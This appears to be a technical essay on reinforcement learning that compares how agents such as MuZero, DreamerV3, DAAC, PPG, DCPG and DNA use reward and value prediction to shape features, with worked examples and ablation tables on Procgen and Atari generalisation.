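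0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 11 = 10.71

This is its exact value under a policy that takes each door half the time, even though no loss compared a prediction with a return.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove a general version. For fixed features and linear predictions, learning the value directly and chaining one-step predictions lead to the same solution. The error in the value is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a combination of the one-step errors. With γ = 0.99 this factor is 100, so small one-step errors can still allow a large error in the value. The practical algorithm departs from the theory in several ways, including predicting the next state's features without the next action, so that the target doesn't depend directly on the current policy, and using a non-linear value function to compensate.

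Their ablations, which changed one part of the agent at a time, show how much some of these choices matter. Each figure below is the average change in score over five runs.

| Change to MR.Q | Gym locomotion (1 = score of TD3) | Robot control from body state (out of 1,000) | Robot control from images (out of 1,000) | Atari (1 = human score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the encoders with the value loss instead | −0.56 | −190 | −70 | −0.78 |
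| Use squared error for the reward prediction | +0.10 | −60 | −50 | −0.79 |
| Use a linear value function | −1.17 | −580 | −410 | −1.35 |

The first row compares the two ways of building features most directly. Predicting rewards and dynamics worked better than predicting returns in all four sets of tasks, though only slightly better for robot control from images, the setting in which DrQ succeeded. Fujimoto and colleagues did not test removing only the reward loss, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of predicting rewards from the effect of predicting dynamics.

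MR.Q normally predicts reward as probabilities over ranges of values. Training it with an ordinary squared error instead (second row) lowered Atari performance about as much as abandoning the whole scheme, which indirectly suggests that learning to predict reward well matters a great deal there. The same change did no harm on Gym's locomotion tasks.

MR.Q is trained so that a linear layer can predict the next reward from its state-action features. The features also contain much of what is needed to predict the return, but extracting the return evidently takes more computation, since performance collapses with a linear value function.

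*Beyond Isolation* (2026) uses MR.Q's encoder training for continuous control, and *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for agents that learn many tasks at once. The latter emphasises that MR.Q never plans or simulates future trajectories. It predicts the future during training only to improve its features.

### Practising on predicted rewards

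The Dreamer agents learn a similar model, called a world model, and then train the actor and critic inside it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on drone control, still treats DreamerV3 as representative of the approach. The world model summarises the agent's observations so far in a list of features. It learns by predicting the next features, the reward and whether the episode continues, and by reconstructing the observation.

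The actor and critic are separate networks that both take these features as input. In the paper's equations, each network's loss trains only that network's weights, so the actor depends entirely on features shaped by the world model's losses.

Predicting reward is only one of those losses. Reconstructing an image involves thousands of pixel values, while the reward is a single number. *MuDreamer* (2024) points out that reconstruction forces all the information in the observation through the model's hidden state. Dreamer's features would therefore probably represent a maze in some detail even if the maze contained no reward.

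Predicted reward has a larger role in training the actor. From a remembered starting point, the actor chooses actions and the world model predicts their consequences for 16 steps. The training code combines the predicted rewards with the critic's estimate of later reward to compute the return. In the maze, the reward of 2 for the coin would come from the reward head, not the game. If the reward head also predicted this reward for yellow door handles, training inside the world model would make the actor more likely to approach them until real experience corrected the error.

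Hafner and colleagues ran into a related problem at the start of training, when the randomly initialised reward head and critic could predict large rewards, which delayed learning. They solved it by initialising the output weights of both to zero.

When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it does not use predicted reward or value. The actor takes the current features as input and samples an action "without lookahead planning".

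### Consulting predictions before each move

MuZero looks ahead using a learned model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes its network, which has three parts. The first turns the observation into features. The second takes these features and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next features. The third predicts a policy and a value from the features, like the two heads of a shared actor-critic network. A joint loss trains all three parts to predict rewards, values and policies up to five steps ahead. MuZero doesn't reconstruct the observation, so its features need to keep only what helps with these predictions.

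Before each move, MuZero runs a search, with 50 simulations in Atari games and 800 in board games. A simulation follows a sequence of possible actions, adds up the discounted predicted rewards along the way, and adds the discounted predicted value of the state where it stops. MuZero averages these totals to estimate the return from each action it has tried. At each point in a simulation, it picks the action with the highest score

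Q̄(s, a) + 1.25 · P(s, a) · √N / (1 + N_a)

Q̄ is the estimated return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P is the policy head's probability for the action. N counts how often the search has tried any action from this state, and N_a counts how often it has tried this one. (The full formula has another term, which is very small for searches of this size.)

Suppose the policy head gives the left door a probability of 80%, and the search has tried the left door four times and the right door once. The model correctly predicts rewards of 10 and 12 for the left and right doors, which become 0 and 1 after rescaling. The left door scores 0 + 1.25 × 0.8 × √5/5 = 0.45, and the right door scores 1 + 1.25 × 0.2 × √5/2 = 1.28. The next simulation therefore goes right, even though the policy head gives the left door a higher probability. MuZero can rank the doors because its model predicts what follows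 from each.

After its search, MuZero is more likely to choose actions that the search tried more often. The policy head learns to predict how often the search tries each action, so the policy loss also shapes the features.

An agent can use predicted returns to choose actions without searching. Kostrikov and colleagues also built a version of DrQ for Atari games. It is based on DQN, which has no separate actor. DQN's network predicts a return for every action, and the agent picks the action with the highest prediction. Both versions of DrQ learn image features by predicting returns, but only the Atari version compares those predictions when it acts.

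| Agent | Losses that train the features | Does the actor's own loss train them? | Predicted reward or value consulted when acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-AE | Return prediction and image reconstruction | Not the shared convolutions | No |
| DrQ with SAC | Return prediction on shifted images | Not the shared convolutions | No |
| DrQ with DQN | Return prediction on shifted images | No separate actor | Yes, the return of each action |
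| UNREAL | Policy, value, next reward and control of screen regions | Yes | No, but the latest reward is an input |
| MR.Q | Reward, next features and end of episode | No | No |
| DreamerV3 | Observation, reward, next features and continuation | No | No |
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy | Yes, by imitating the search | Yes, through search |

In the agents marked "No" in the last column, predicted reward can affect an action only through earlier training, but in MuZero, changing the value head's output during a search can change the next move. This may or may not amount to wanting reward.

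MuZero's play depends on these predictions more in some games than in others. In Go, the trained agent kept improving as Schrittwieser and colleagues increased its search time, up to about a hundred times that used in training. On Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero still played the Atari games well with a single simulation, when the policy head alone determines the move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy head had learned to reproduce the benefits of search. If so, predicted reward and value shaped the policy head's choices during training, and it could later make many of the same choices without using either prediction.

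## What happens when policy and value get separate networks

When the actor and critic have separate networks, the value loss can no longer change the features the policy uses. This removes a source of interference, but the actor may also lose its best source of useful features. In experiments, the more important effect seems to vary by game. In some games, agents with separate networks hardly learn at all, and in others they do better than agents with a shared network.

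### One network for Go

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), gave it a single torso with a policy head and a value head, where its predecessor AlphaGo had separate networks. For each position, training minimised

(z − v)² − Σ π_a · log p_a + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the value head's prediction of it, π_a is how often a search favoured move a, and p_a is the policy head's probability for that move. The last term discourages large weights.

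*Mastering the game of Go* credits the combined network, along with a low weight on the value error, with avoiding the overfitting to values seen in earlier work. That overfitting could arise because a game of 200 moves gives the policy head 200 different search results to imitate but has only one winner. A network trained only to predict winners can do well by memorising which game a position comes from. Memorising games is less useful if the same features also have to predict the search's moves.

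The low weight complicates this argument because it could have reduced overfitting by itself. It must belong to another version of the training, since the formula above weights the two errors equally.

Go also suits a shared network unusually well. AlphaGo Zero's policy head is trained to match the results of a search, which is a much steadier training signal than the advantages PPO uses. And the players see the whole board, so the position contains what the network needs to estimate who is winning, whereas in many video games the screen shows only part of the level.

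### Two levels of Ninja

Raileanu and Fergus argue that in such games a shared network causes the policy to overfit. They tested this on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games. In each game, a program generates levels that differ in their layouts, backgrounds and objects. In the usual test of generalisation, an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then plays levels it has never seen.

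Their example comes from Ninja, a platform game in which the goal is always to the right and reaching it gives a reward of 10. Two levels start with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The correct action is the same in both. A trained PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue level in 50.

With a discount factor of 0.999, which Cobbe and colleagues use for Procgen, the two starting values are

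10 × 0.999²⁴ = 9.76 and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ = 9.51

With a discount factor of 0.99, the two values would be 7.86 and 6.05. If the torso produces the same features for both screens, the value head must make the same prediction for both. The best single prediction is the midpoint, 9.64 in the first case, which leaves an error of about 0.13 on each level. Training on the value loss can remove this error only if the torso learns to tell the levels apart, which it can do from the background colour alone. The policy loss does not require this distinction, because moving right is correct in both levels.

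The agent has plenty of opportunity to memorise backgrounds. If 25 million steps are spread evenly over 200 levels, each level gets 125,000 steps, or 2,500 complete episodes of 50 steps. Memorising is also the only way to predict these values accurately, because nothing on the first screen shows how long the level is. Even a perfect player could not predict a new level's value from that screen.

A torso that encodes the background can harm the policy if the policy head uses those features, but the head can also ignore them. Suppose jumping early happened to work on the level with the black background. The background then predicts the right action there just as well as the bomb's position does, and nothing in the training levels favours one cue over the other. On a new level with a green background, the background feature takes an arbitrary value that could shift the action probabilities.

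Raileanu and Fergus give evidence that shared networks memorise levels. They plotted the predicted value over the course of a Ninja episode. For a PPO agent trained on 200 levels, it rose in almost a straight line, as the true value does, so the network apparently encoded information about how many steps remained. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend and generalised better.

They also trained PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels were worse at predicting value at the end of training, as measured by value loss, but scored better on new levels, which fits the argument. But the number of levels could explain both results. More levels are harder to memorise, which raises the value loss, and more varied training should help an agent generalise even if its actor and critic share nothing. Keeping the levels fixed and changing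 the network would be better evidence.

### Predicting the advantage instead

Cobbe and colleagues tried training separate policy and value networks on Procgen without changing anything else. This led to "drastically worse training performance" and no sign of progress in many games. Raileanu and Fergus reject the approach for this reason and conclude that the actor needs to learn from something besides the policy gradient.

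Their agent, DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), has its actor predict the advantage. Training goes as follows:

1. The agent plays, and the training code estimates the advantage Â of each action using the predictions of a separate value network.
2. The policy network trains on PPO's usual policy and entropy terms. It also has a second head that takes the chosen action into account and predicts its advantage, with the loss (A(s, a) − Â)².
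3. After every few policy updates, the value network trains on the discounted returns. Its loss never reaches the policy network.

The Ninja levels show why the advantage might be a better target. Suppose the policy always moves right. Standing still for one step delays the reward by a step, so the advantage of that action is 9.76 × (0.999 − 1) = −0.0098 on the black level and −0.0095 on the blue one. The levels' values differ by 0.25, but these advantages differ by only 0.0003. Nearly all the variation in the advantage comes from the action, so information about the background would barely improve an advantage head's predictions.

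IDAAC (invariant DAAC) also tries to remove information about elapsed time from the actor's features. A small extra network, the discriminator, receives the features of two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability D that the first came earlier. The discriminator trains to get this right, while the policy's torso trains to leave it undecided by minimising

−½ log D − ½ log(1 − D)

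This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when D is 0.5. It rises to 1.20 when the discriminator assigns 90% probability to one order. Features that reveal the agent's progress through the level therefore increase the loss, as would a feature that counted down the steps to the reward.

Raileanu and Fergus scale their scores so that PPO gets 100 on both the training levels and the new ones. In Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), a method from Cobbe and colleagues, the actor learns to predict returns.

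| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG performed best on the training levels, despite the claim in the paper's text that DAAC and IDAAC beat every other method there too. On new levels, DAAC and IDAAC did better than PPG, which fits the Ninja argument if training the actor to predict returns encourages it to memorise. The discriminator added only 1.4 points on new levels, with a standard deviation of about 6 between runs, so its benefit on Procgen is unproven.

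Two ablations on four games test the cause more directly. DVAC keeps the two networks but has the actor predict the value instead of the advantage. AAC uses a single network, trained on the policy, the value and the advantage together. DAAC did better than both on new levels. The DVAC result suggests that predicting values can harm the actor's generalisation even when the critic has its own network. But Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting the advantage works better.

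DAAC and IDAAC also beat PPO and PPG on simulated control tasks with a video playing in the background. The video was unrelated to the task and changed between episodes, so these tasks are a fairly direct test of whether an agent learns to ignore irrelevant scenery.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared PPO and DAAC by their "update dimension", roughly the number of independent ways in which a network's outputs change as it learns from different states. A low number means that learning about one state also changes the outputs for many others. DAAC's actor had a lower update dimension than PPO's network early in training in several games, and DAAC's critic had a higher one. This fits the idea that value prediction pushes a network to treat states individually. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value loss, because DAAC's actor also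 predicts advantages, unlike PPO's.

DAAC is still in use. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* adopts it because the agent has to generalise. The advantage head is evaluated only during policy updates, so it does not directly affect the agent's choices.

### Value distillation in a separate phase

PPG also keeps a separate critic, but it has periodic auxiliary phases that train the actor's torso to predict returns. With Cobbe and colleagues' settings, each round of policy training uses 65,536 steps, from 256 copies of the game running for 256 steps each. One auxiliary phase follows every 32 rounds, or about 2.1 million steps, so a run of 100 million steps contains fewer than 50 auxiliary phases.

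In the auxiliary phase, the policy network makes six passes over all the stored states and minimises

½ (V_π(s) − target)² + KL(old policy, new policy)

V_π is the return predicted by the extra value head on the actor's torso. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the action probabilities have moved since the phase began. If the policy gave the action "right" a probability of 80% and a change in the features lowers this to 70%, the penalty is about 0.026. Distillation therefore tends to make such a change only if it reduces the value term by at least that amount.

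A torso can change in many ways without affecting the action probabilities, so the penalty does little to stop it from learning features that predict returns. Later policy training can then use those features.

Cobbe and colleagues varied several of these choices. Performance improved with more passes per auxiliary phase, up to about six, but fell when the phases came too often, presumably because each one slightly disturbs the policy despite the penalty. The policy needed only one pass over each batch. PPO does best with three, apparently because its value function needs them and a shared network has to train the policy and value function on the same schedule.

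The auxiliary phase could help by improving the actor's features or by making the critic's advantages more accurate. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that the features matter more on Procgen. Their single-network version, in which the value gradient reaches the torso only during the auxiliary phases, supports this because it performed almost as well as the two-network version. The method therefore did not need two networks, though it apparently did need return prediction to shape the actor's features at some point.

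PPG doesn't stop the memorisation that Raileanu and Fergus describe. They found that when PPG was trained on 200 levels, its predicted value rose steadily over an episode, as PPO's did. Cobbe and colleagues had no reason to notice a problem, since they trained and evaluated their agents on the full range of levels, which left no small fixed set to memorise.

### A shared network with a delayed critic

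*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* accepts that critics memorise levels but proposes a different remedy. Its method, delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), returns to a single shared network and trains the value function less often and on more data.

The paper first measures the memorisation through the critic's "stiffness", the average cosine between the value-loss gradients of two states. When stiffness is high, learning the value of one state tends to improve the prediction for others. When it is low, the network learns states more or less one by one. The stiffness of PPG's critic fell as PPG trained on more levels, even though that critic is a separate network, so separation does not stop the critic from memorising.

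The paper then tried constraining the critic in two ways, by lowering its discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995 and by penalising large predictions. Averaged over all the games, each change improved PPG's scores on training levels and on new ones. The improvement from the lower discount factor means that memorising the length of a level, as in the Ninja argument, can't be the whole problem. At 0.995 the two starting values are 8.87 and 7.78, which are further apart than before, so the critic gains more accuracy by distinguishing the backgrounds.

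Both penalties had a drawback. On BigFish, the critic's predictions levelled off too early and stayed below the true values. DCPG avoids this by alternating two phases:

- While the policy trains, a penalty keeps the shared network's value predictions where they were.
- In a less frequent auxiliary phase, the network trains on the value loss using all the stored data, and a KL penalty keeps the policy where it was.

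The critic lags behind the improving policy, so its predictions are too low early in training and approach the true values later. DCPG's critic also had higher stiffness than PPG's.

The paper tested these methods with 200 training levels and 25 million steps, as Raileanu and Fergus did, but its results for the existing methods differed from theirs.

| Agent | Shared torso? | What the actor's torso learns to predict | New levels, Raileanu and Fergus | New levels, DCPG experiments |
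|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Return, throughout training | 100 | 100 |
| DAAC | No | Advantage | 162.3 | 136.7 |
| PPG | No | Return, in separate phases | 152.2 | 160.3 |
| DCPG | Yes | Return, in separate phases | not tested | 184.5 |

DAAC scored higher than PPG in Raileanu and Fergus's published results but well below it in the DCPG paper's comparison. The DCPG paper notes that the earlier results used different training settings for each game, while its own comparison used one setting for all 16. DAAC's lead over PPG therefore seems to depend on tuning. In the new comparison, DAAC scored less than half as much as PPO on Miner, 4.4 against 9.2. On Ninja, DAAC and PPG both averaged 6.7 and PPO averaged 5.7. If predicting returns were the main obstacle in Ninja, DAAC should have beaten PPG there.

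These averages depend heavily on BigFish, where PPO scored 3.4 and DCPG 23.1, nearly seven times as much. Without that game, the averages fall to about 116 for DAAC, 139 for PPG and 152 for DCPG, with smaller gaps but the same order.

DCPG's score is strong evidence against the simplest version of Raileanu and Fergus's claim. DCPG shares one torso between actor and critic and trains it to predict returns, yet it generalised better than either method with two networks. The schedule of value training seems to matter more than whether the networks are separate. Predictions that don't involve reward can also help. Training the shared network to recognise which next states and actions are consistent with each other raised the score from 184.5 to 202.2.

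Researchers also disagree about whether overfitting in the critic is harmful. PPO uses the critic only to compute advantages for states the agent has just visited, so the critic may never need to generalise to new levels. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) conjectures that DAAC succeeds partly because its separate critic is free to overfit. The paper's method trains a network to tolerate small rearrangements of its features. On a few Procgen games, it worked better when applied to the actor alone than to both the actor and the critic.

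An ablation of DCPG helps reconcile the two views. It added a separate critic, trained as intensively as PPG's, to compute the advantages, and used the delayed value loss only to train the actor's features. This agent still generalised better than PPG on the four games shown. The delayed loss therefore helps through the features, even when the advantages come from a critic that PPG's schedule leaves prone to memorising. This suggests that much of the harm from value memorisation comes through its effect on the policy's features, though it doesn't prove that an overfitted critic is harmless.

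### When the policy gradient is the noisy one

Raileanu and Fergus worry about how the value loss affects the policy, while Aitchison and Sweetser, in *DNA* (2022), are more concerned about how the policy gradient affects the value function.

For each loss, they estimated the ratio of noise to signal in the gradient from a single sample,

σ = √(tr(Σ) / |G|²)

where G is the true gradient, |G| is its length, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of single-sample gradients around it. On three Atari games, σ averaged 220.5 for the policy and 17.5 for the value function at the end of training, a ratio of 12.6. Averaging over a batch of n samples divides the noise by √n. With 2,048 samples, the policy noise is still about 4.9 times as long as the true gradient, while the value noise is only about 0.4 times as long. In a shared torso, both kinds of noise reach the same weights.

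A toy experiment shows how this could do damage. Aitchison and Sweetser trained one network to learn two unrelated curves, sin(5x) and cos(5x), and compared it with two smaller networks that together had the same number of weights. As they added noise to the first curve's data, the shared network eventually got worse at the second curve too, while the separate network for the second curve was unaffected. The effect disappeared in shallower networks.

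Their agent, DNA (dual network architecture), trains in three steps on each batch of experience:

1. The policy network trains on PPO's policy objective, with large mini-batches and advantages that favour low noise over low bias (λ = 0.8).
2. The value network trains on the value loss, with smaller mini-batches and targets that favour low bias (λ = 0.95).
3. The policy network learns to match the value network's predictions through an extra head, with a KL penalty on changes to the policy.

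The last step resembles PPG's auxiliary phase, but its targets are the value network's outputs instead of returns from the game. These outputs are much less noisy than individual returns, and the policy network can certainly represent them because both networks have the same design. DNA also distils after every batch and doesn't store older experience.

On Atari-5, a set of five games chosen to predict scores on the full collection of 57, the full agent scored 252. *DNA* reports what happened when parts of it were removed:

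| Agent | Atari-5 score |
|---|---|
| Full DNA | 252 |
| Without distillation | 226 |
| Same mini-batch size for all steps | 195 |
| Same λ for policy and value | 191 |
| Basic PPO with one shared network | 81 |

Without distillation, DNA's actor and critic are completely separate, and the agent still scored almost three times as much as basic PPO. But basic PPO also lacks DNA's larger policy batches and separate λ values. Removing distillation, the larger batches and the separate λ values would together lower the score to about 133 if their individual effects simply multiplied. The further drop to basic PPO's 81 might come from sharing a network, or the changes might interact. The study has no agent that differs from full DNA only in sharing a torso.

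Comparisons with a tuned version of PPO are fairer. It had a wider torso, so both agents had about 3.5 million weights. Over all 57 Atari games, DNA's median score was 207% of a human player's and PPO's was 155%, with one run per game. On eight simulated robot tasks, DNA did better on five and about the same on three.

In a small test on three Atari games, distilling a random projection to 16 numbers also beat no distillation. If that result held up over more than one run, it would suggest that part of the benefit comes from giving the actor's torso any steady target, whether or not it predicts reward.

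### Do separate networks help PPO or hurt it?

Cobbe and colleagues found that sharing features was critical on Procgen, while DNA did well on Atari without sharing. The experiments differ in several ways, so the findings contradict each other less than they seem to.

| | Plain separate PPO (Cobbe and colleagues) | DAAC | DNA without distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Procgen | Procgen | Atari |
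| Training levels | Full range | 200 | The standard games, without generated levels |
| Steps | 100 million | 25 million | 50 million |
| What else trains the actor's torso? | Nothing | Advantage prediction | Nothing |
| Compared with shared PPO | Much worse | Better on new levels | Better, but with other changes |

DAAC's results are consistent with those of Cobbe and colleagues, because DAAC separates the networks but replaces the lost training signal with another one, as do PPG and full DNA. Their success shows that an actor doesn't need to share a torso with the critic, but not that a Procgen actor can learn good features from the policy gradient alone. The advantage is computed from reward, so DAAC's actor still learns about reward, though in a form that distinguishes between actions.

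The real conflict is between the first and last columns, where only the policy objective trains the actor's torso. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that sharing matters on Procgen because the inputs are images, and that it is often unnecessary when the input is a short list of numbers. This fits the robot tasks, where PPO has used separate networks from the start. But Atari agents also learn from images, and DNA worked there without sharing.

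Noise alone doesn't explain the difference either. Larger batches should make the policy gradient less noisy, but Procgen's separate actor failed with mini-batches of 8,192 steps, while DNA's policy trained on mini-batches of 2,048.

The variety of levels is a more promising explanation. An Atari agent sees similar screens thousands of times, so it can eventually learn which objects matter even from a weak training signal. On Procgen's full range of levels, the backgrounds and layouts keep changing, and the actor has to learn from noisy advantages which parts of the image matter for its choices. Return prediction gives it a steadier signal for learning this. With only 200 levels, the same signal can also teach it to recognise individual levels. This would explain why sharing helps an agent learn Procgen but can hurt its performance on new levels. A proper test would require running plain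 separate PPO on both benchmarks with the same code and settings.

DNA's own Procgen results fit this account only loosely. On the hard version of the benchmark, DNA's normalised score was 0.65, against 0.49 for its PPO baseline and 0.75 for PPG. But DNA and PPO were run once each, and Cobbe and colleagues' version of PPO scores 0.58, which would cut DNA's lead by more than half.

More recently, Garcin and colleagues found that once the networks are separate, the actor's features focus on information relevant to choosing actions, while the critic's specialise in value and in how the environment changes. They also found that a separate critic is important for exploration. Even without shared weights, the critic's predictions affect the actor's training through the advantages, and therefore affect which parts of the game the agent encounters next.

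## How much information about returns the acting network holds

Garcin and colleagues found that, in agents trained on Procgen, a separate actor's features contained 37% more information about the return than those of a shared torso, even though the value loss never trains a separate actor.

### Measuring information in features

The mutual information between two quantities X and Y, or how much knowing one narrows down the other, is

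I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the return from a fork in a maze is equally likely to be 10 or 12, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. A feature that always distinguishes the two cases has one bit of information about the return. A feature that gets it right three times in four has only 0.19 bits, and a feature that is unrelated to the return has none.

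If Z stands for the torso's features at one step and Z′ for its features at the next, the paper's four measures are:

- Level information, I(Z; L), is high when the features reveal which training level the agent is in.
- Return information, I(Z; V), is high when they reveal the return the agent goes on to collect. (Despite the letter V, the paper computes this from actual rewards and not from the critic's predictions.)
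- Action information, I((Z, Z′); A), is high when the features from two consecutive steps reveal which action the agent took between them.
- Successor information, I(Z; Z′), is high when the features at one step reveal which features come next.

Garcin and colleagues estimated these by letting each trained agent play 65,536 more steps on its training levels and sampling 4,096 of them. Their estimator compares each sample with its nearest neighbours. Roughly, if steps with similar features also have similar returns, the return information is high.

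These estimates show what a network encodes but not what its policy uses, because the paper doesn't test whether altering features changes the agent's actions.

### An inspector on an assembly line

The paper uses the example of an agent inspecting parts on an assembly line to explain why an actor and a critic should need different features. Each level has its own part specifications, number of parts, and order of parts. The agent sees all of this and the current part, which it accepts or rejects. Correct decisions earn more reward than mistakes, and accepting a defective part ends the episode.

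In a simple example with no discounting, an inspector accepts or rejects each of the three parts in a level, earning 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake. The actor's features only need to distinguish whether the current part should be accepted or rejected, so two feature states are enough, however many levels there are. The critic's features need to distinguish how many parts are left, because a perfect inspector earns 1 for each. In this level that takes three states, for the values 3, 2 and 1.

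The two sets of features differ on all four measures. If defects occur at random, the actor's current state gives no information about its next one, but it does reveal the action. The critic's states follow a fixed order, from 3 to 2 to 1, so each gives a lot of information about the next. They reveal nothing about the action, because a perfect inspector's count falls by one whether it accepts or rejects. They also help identify the level, since a value of 8 can only occur in a level with at least eight parts.

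An agent with only the critic's features could not follow the best policy, because it would know how many parts were left but not whether the current one was defective. If half the parts are defective, its best option is to reject everything, which earns 1.5 on average instead of 3. Garcin and colleagues describe always rejecting as the best response in their example, but this holds only if defects are fairly common or the line is fairly long. With one defective part in five, accepting everything would earn about 1.95 and rejecting everything only 0.6.

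The paper concludes that a shared torso generally can't be optimal for both the actor and the critic, but its definition of optimal requires the smallest possible number of states. In the three-part level, a shared torso with six states, one for each combination of value and decision, would let both heads produce exactly correct outputs, and a real torso has room for far more states. The more practical concern is that the critic's states would add information about the level to the policy head's input features.

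### Why level information matters

The paper gives an upper limit on how much better an agent can score on its training levels than on the full range of levels:

gap ≤ √( (2D² / |L|) × I(Z_A; L) )

Here |L| is the number of training levels, Z_A denotes the actor's features, and every state's value lies between −D/2 and D/2. In Ninja, where the reward is 10, D is 20. If the actor's features identify each of 200 training levels perfectly, their information about the level is ln 200, or about 5.3, and the gap can be at most 4.6 points. With 20% less information about the level, the limit falls to 4.1. With 2,000 perfectly identified levels, the limit would be 1.7.

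An actor can be well below this limit if its policy head ignores the level information. Some level information is unavoidable, though. If 10% of the parts are defective in one level and 50% in another, even the inspector's two states are correlated with the level, because "reject" is more common in the second.

A lemma in the paper connects level information to return information. It rests on the identity

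I(Z; L) = [I(Z; V) − I(Z; V | L)] + I(Z; L | V)

The term I(Z; V | L) is the information the features hold about the return once the level is known. The difference in brackets is therefore the level-specific part of the return information. If it grows, level information grows too, unless the last term shrinks enough to offset it. In the two Ninja levels described earlier, the background colour predicts the return only by identifying the level, whereas the distance to a visible goal would help predict it in any level. Training with a value loss favours both kinds of feature, but only the first kind encourages memorisation.

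### What changed when PPO's networks were separated

The main experiment compared PPO with a shared network and with separate networks, trained on the usual 200 levels of each Procgen game. The table shows the change in each measure relative to the shared network.

| Information in the features | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Level | −20% | +35% |
| Return | +37% | +41% |
| Action | +23% | −48% |
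| Successor | −96% | +324% |

Most of these results match the assembly line example. The actor's features lost nearly all their successor information, while the critic's came to hold more than four times as much as the shared torso. Garcin and colleagues point out that neither set of features therefore fully captures how the game changes from step to step, which would require both high action information and high successor information.

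The separate networks also scored better on both training levels and new ones. To check that the extra parameters weren't the reason, the paper compared agents of different sizes, from 0.6 to 4.8 million parameters. An agent with separate networks still did better than one with a shared network and four times as many parameters.

However, the two versions of PPO also trained on different schedules. According to the settings that Garcin and colleagues list, the shared network made three passes over each batch, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic nine. An actor that sees each batch only once has less chance to memorise levels, so the schedule could account for some of the 20% fall in level information. Using the schedule that suits each version is a fair way to compare scores, since one benefit of separating the actor and critic is that their schedules can be set independently.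 But it makes the difference in level information harder to attribute to the architecture alone.

The scores also support the idea that the variety of levels affects whether an actor can learn from the policy objective alone. With only 200 levels, plain separate networks did better than a shared one, unlike in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment on the full range of levels, though again the schedules may differ.

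On Atari, whether separate actor and critic networks work well can depend on how the agent collects its data. In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on ten Atari games. With the default eight parallel copies of the game, performance collapsed when the actor and critic had separate networks. Doubling the number of copies prevented the collapse. More copies provide more data per update, but the variety of the data also seems to help. In a test with ordinary PPO, 128 copies running for 8 steps produced better results than 8 copies running for 128 steps, although both give 1,024 steps. Mayor and colleagues did not measure how much information about returns the networks held, so their experiment tests whether separation helps, but not whether specialised features explain the benefit.

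That explanation has already reached general accounts of the field, such as the discussion of shared networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Why does a separate actor hold more return information?

The actor's return information increases, contrary to what the assembly-line example suggests. The number of parts left can't be inferred from the inspector's two states, so an actor that keeps only the information needed to choose actions should have less return information than a shared torso. The separate PPO actor also has no extra head that predicts returns or advantages, so the critic can affect it only through the advantages in the policy loss.

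Garcin and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that the critic changes which data the agent collects. If the critic's advantage estimates led the policy to spend more time where the goal is visible, the screens would contain more information about the return, and so would the features of almost any network that processed them. This could happen without the actor getting better at extracting that information.

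The other explanation is that knowledge passes from the critic to the actor through the advantages. Training on the advantages might teach the actor's torso to extract more information about returns from the same screens.

To distinguish the two, the paper divides the return information in the features by the return information in the observations O:

C(Z; V) = I(Z; V) / I(O; V)

The result, called compression efficiency, is the share of the available information that the features keep. Garcin and colleagues report these averages for PPO:

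| | Shared torso | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available return information | 89.3% | 90.1% | 93.7% |
| Share of available level information | 65.2% | 52.3% | 88.4% |

The actor's features kept almost the same share of the return information in the screens, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Their total return information rose by 37%, which would mean the screens contained roughly 36% more. The paper's direct measurements of the screens also show an increase. The critic's share rose by only 5%, while its total rose by 41%. Most of the extra return information in both networks therefore seems to come from the screens.

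The policy doesn't choose which level it plays, so the amount of level information on screen hardly changes. The 20% fall in the actor's level information and the 35% rise in the critic's therefore reflect changes in what their torsos extract.

The paper therefore favours the data explanation for PPO, and another set of experiments supports it. When the critic also trained with MICo, a method that arranges features so that the distances between them reflect differences in value, the observations usually contained more return information and more successor information. When the critic trained to predict the game's dynamics, the observations contained more action information. In each case, the extra objective applied only to the critic, but the agent's experience changed in a way that suited that objective.

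A simpler possible explanation is that better agents have more predictable returns. A clumsy agent may die at any moment, whereas a skilled agent's return depends mainly on how far it is from the goal. PPO with separate networks played better, so this could explain some of the 37%. But it doesn't explain the MICo result, because adding MICo to PPO's critic lowered the scores while return information in the observations went up.

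The case against knowledge transfer is less conclusive. The shared torso already kept 89.3% of the available return information, so even perfect extraction could have raised the total by only 12%. The test can rule out transfer as the main cause of a 37% rise, but it could easily miss a small effect. The estimator also sometimes underestimates the information in images, so the shares are uncertain.

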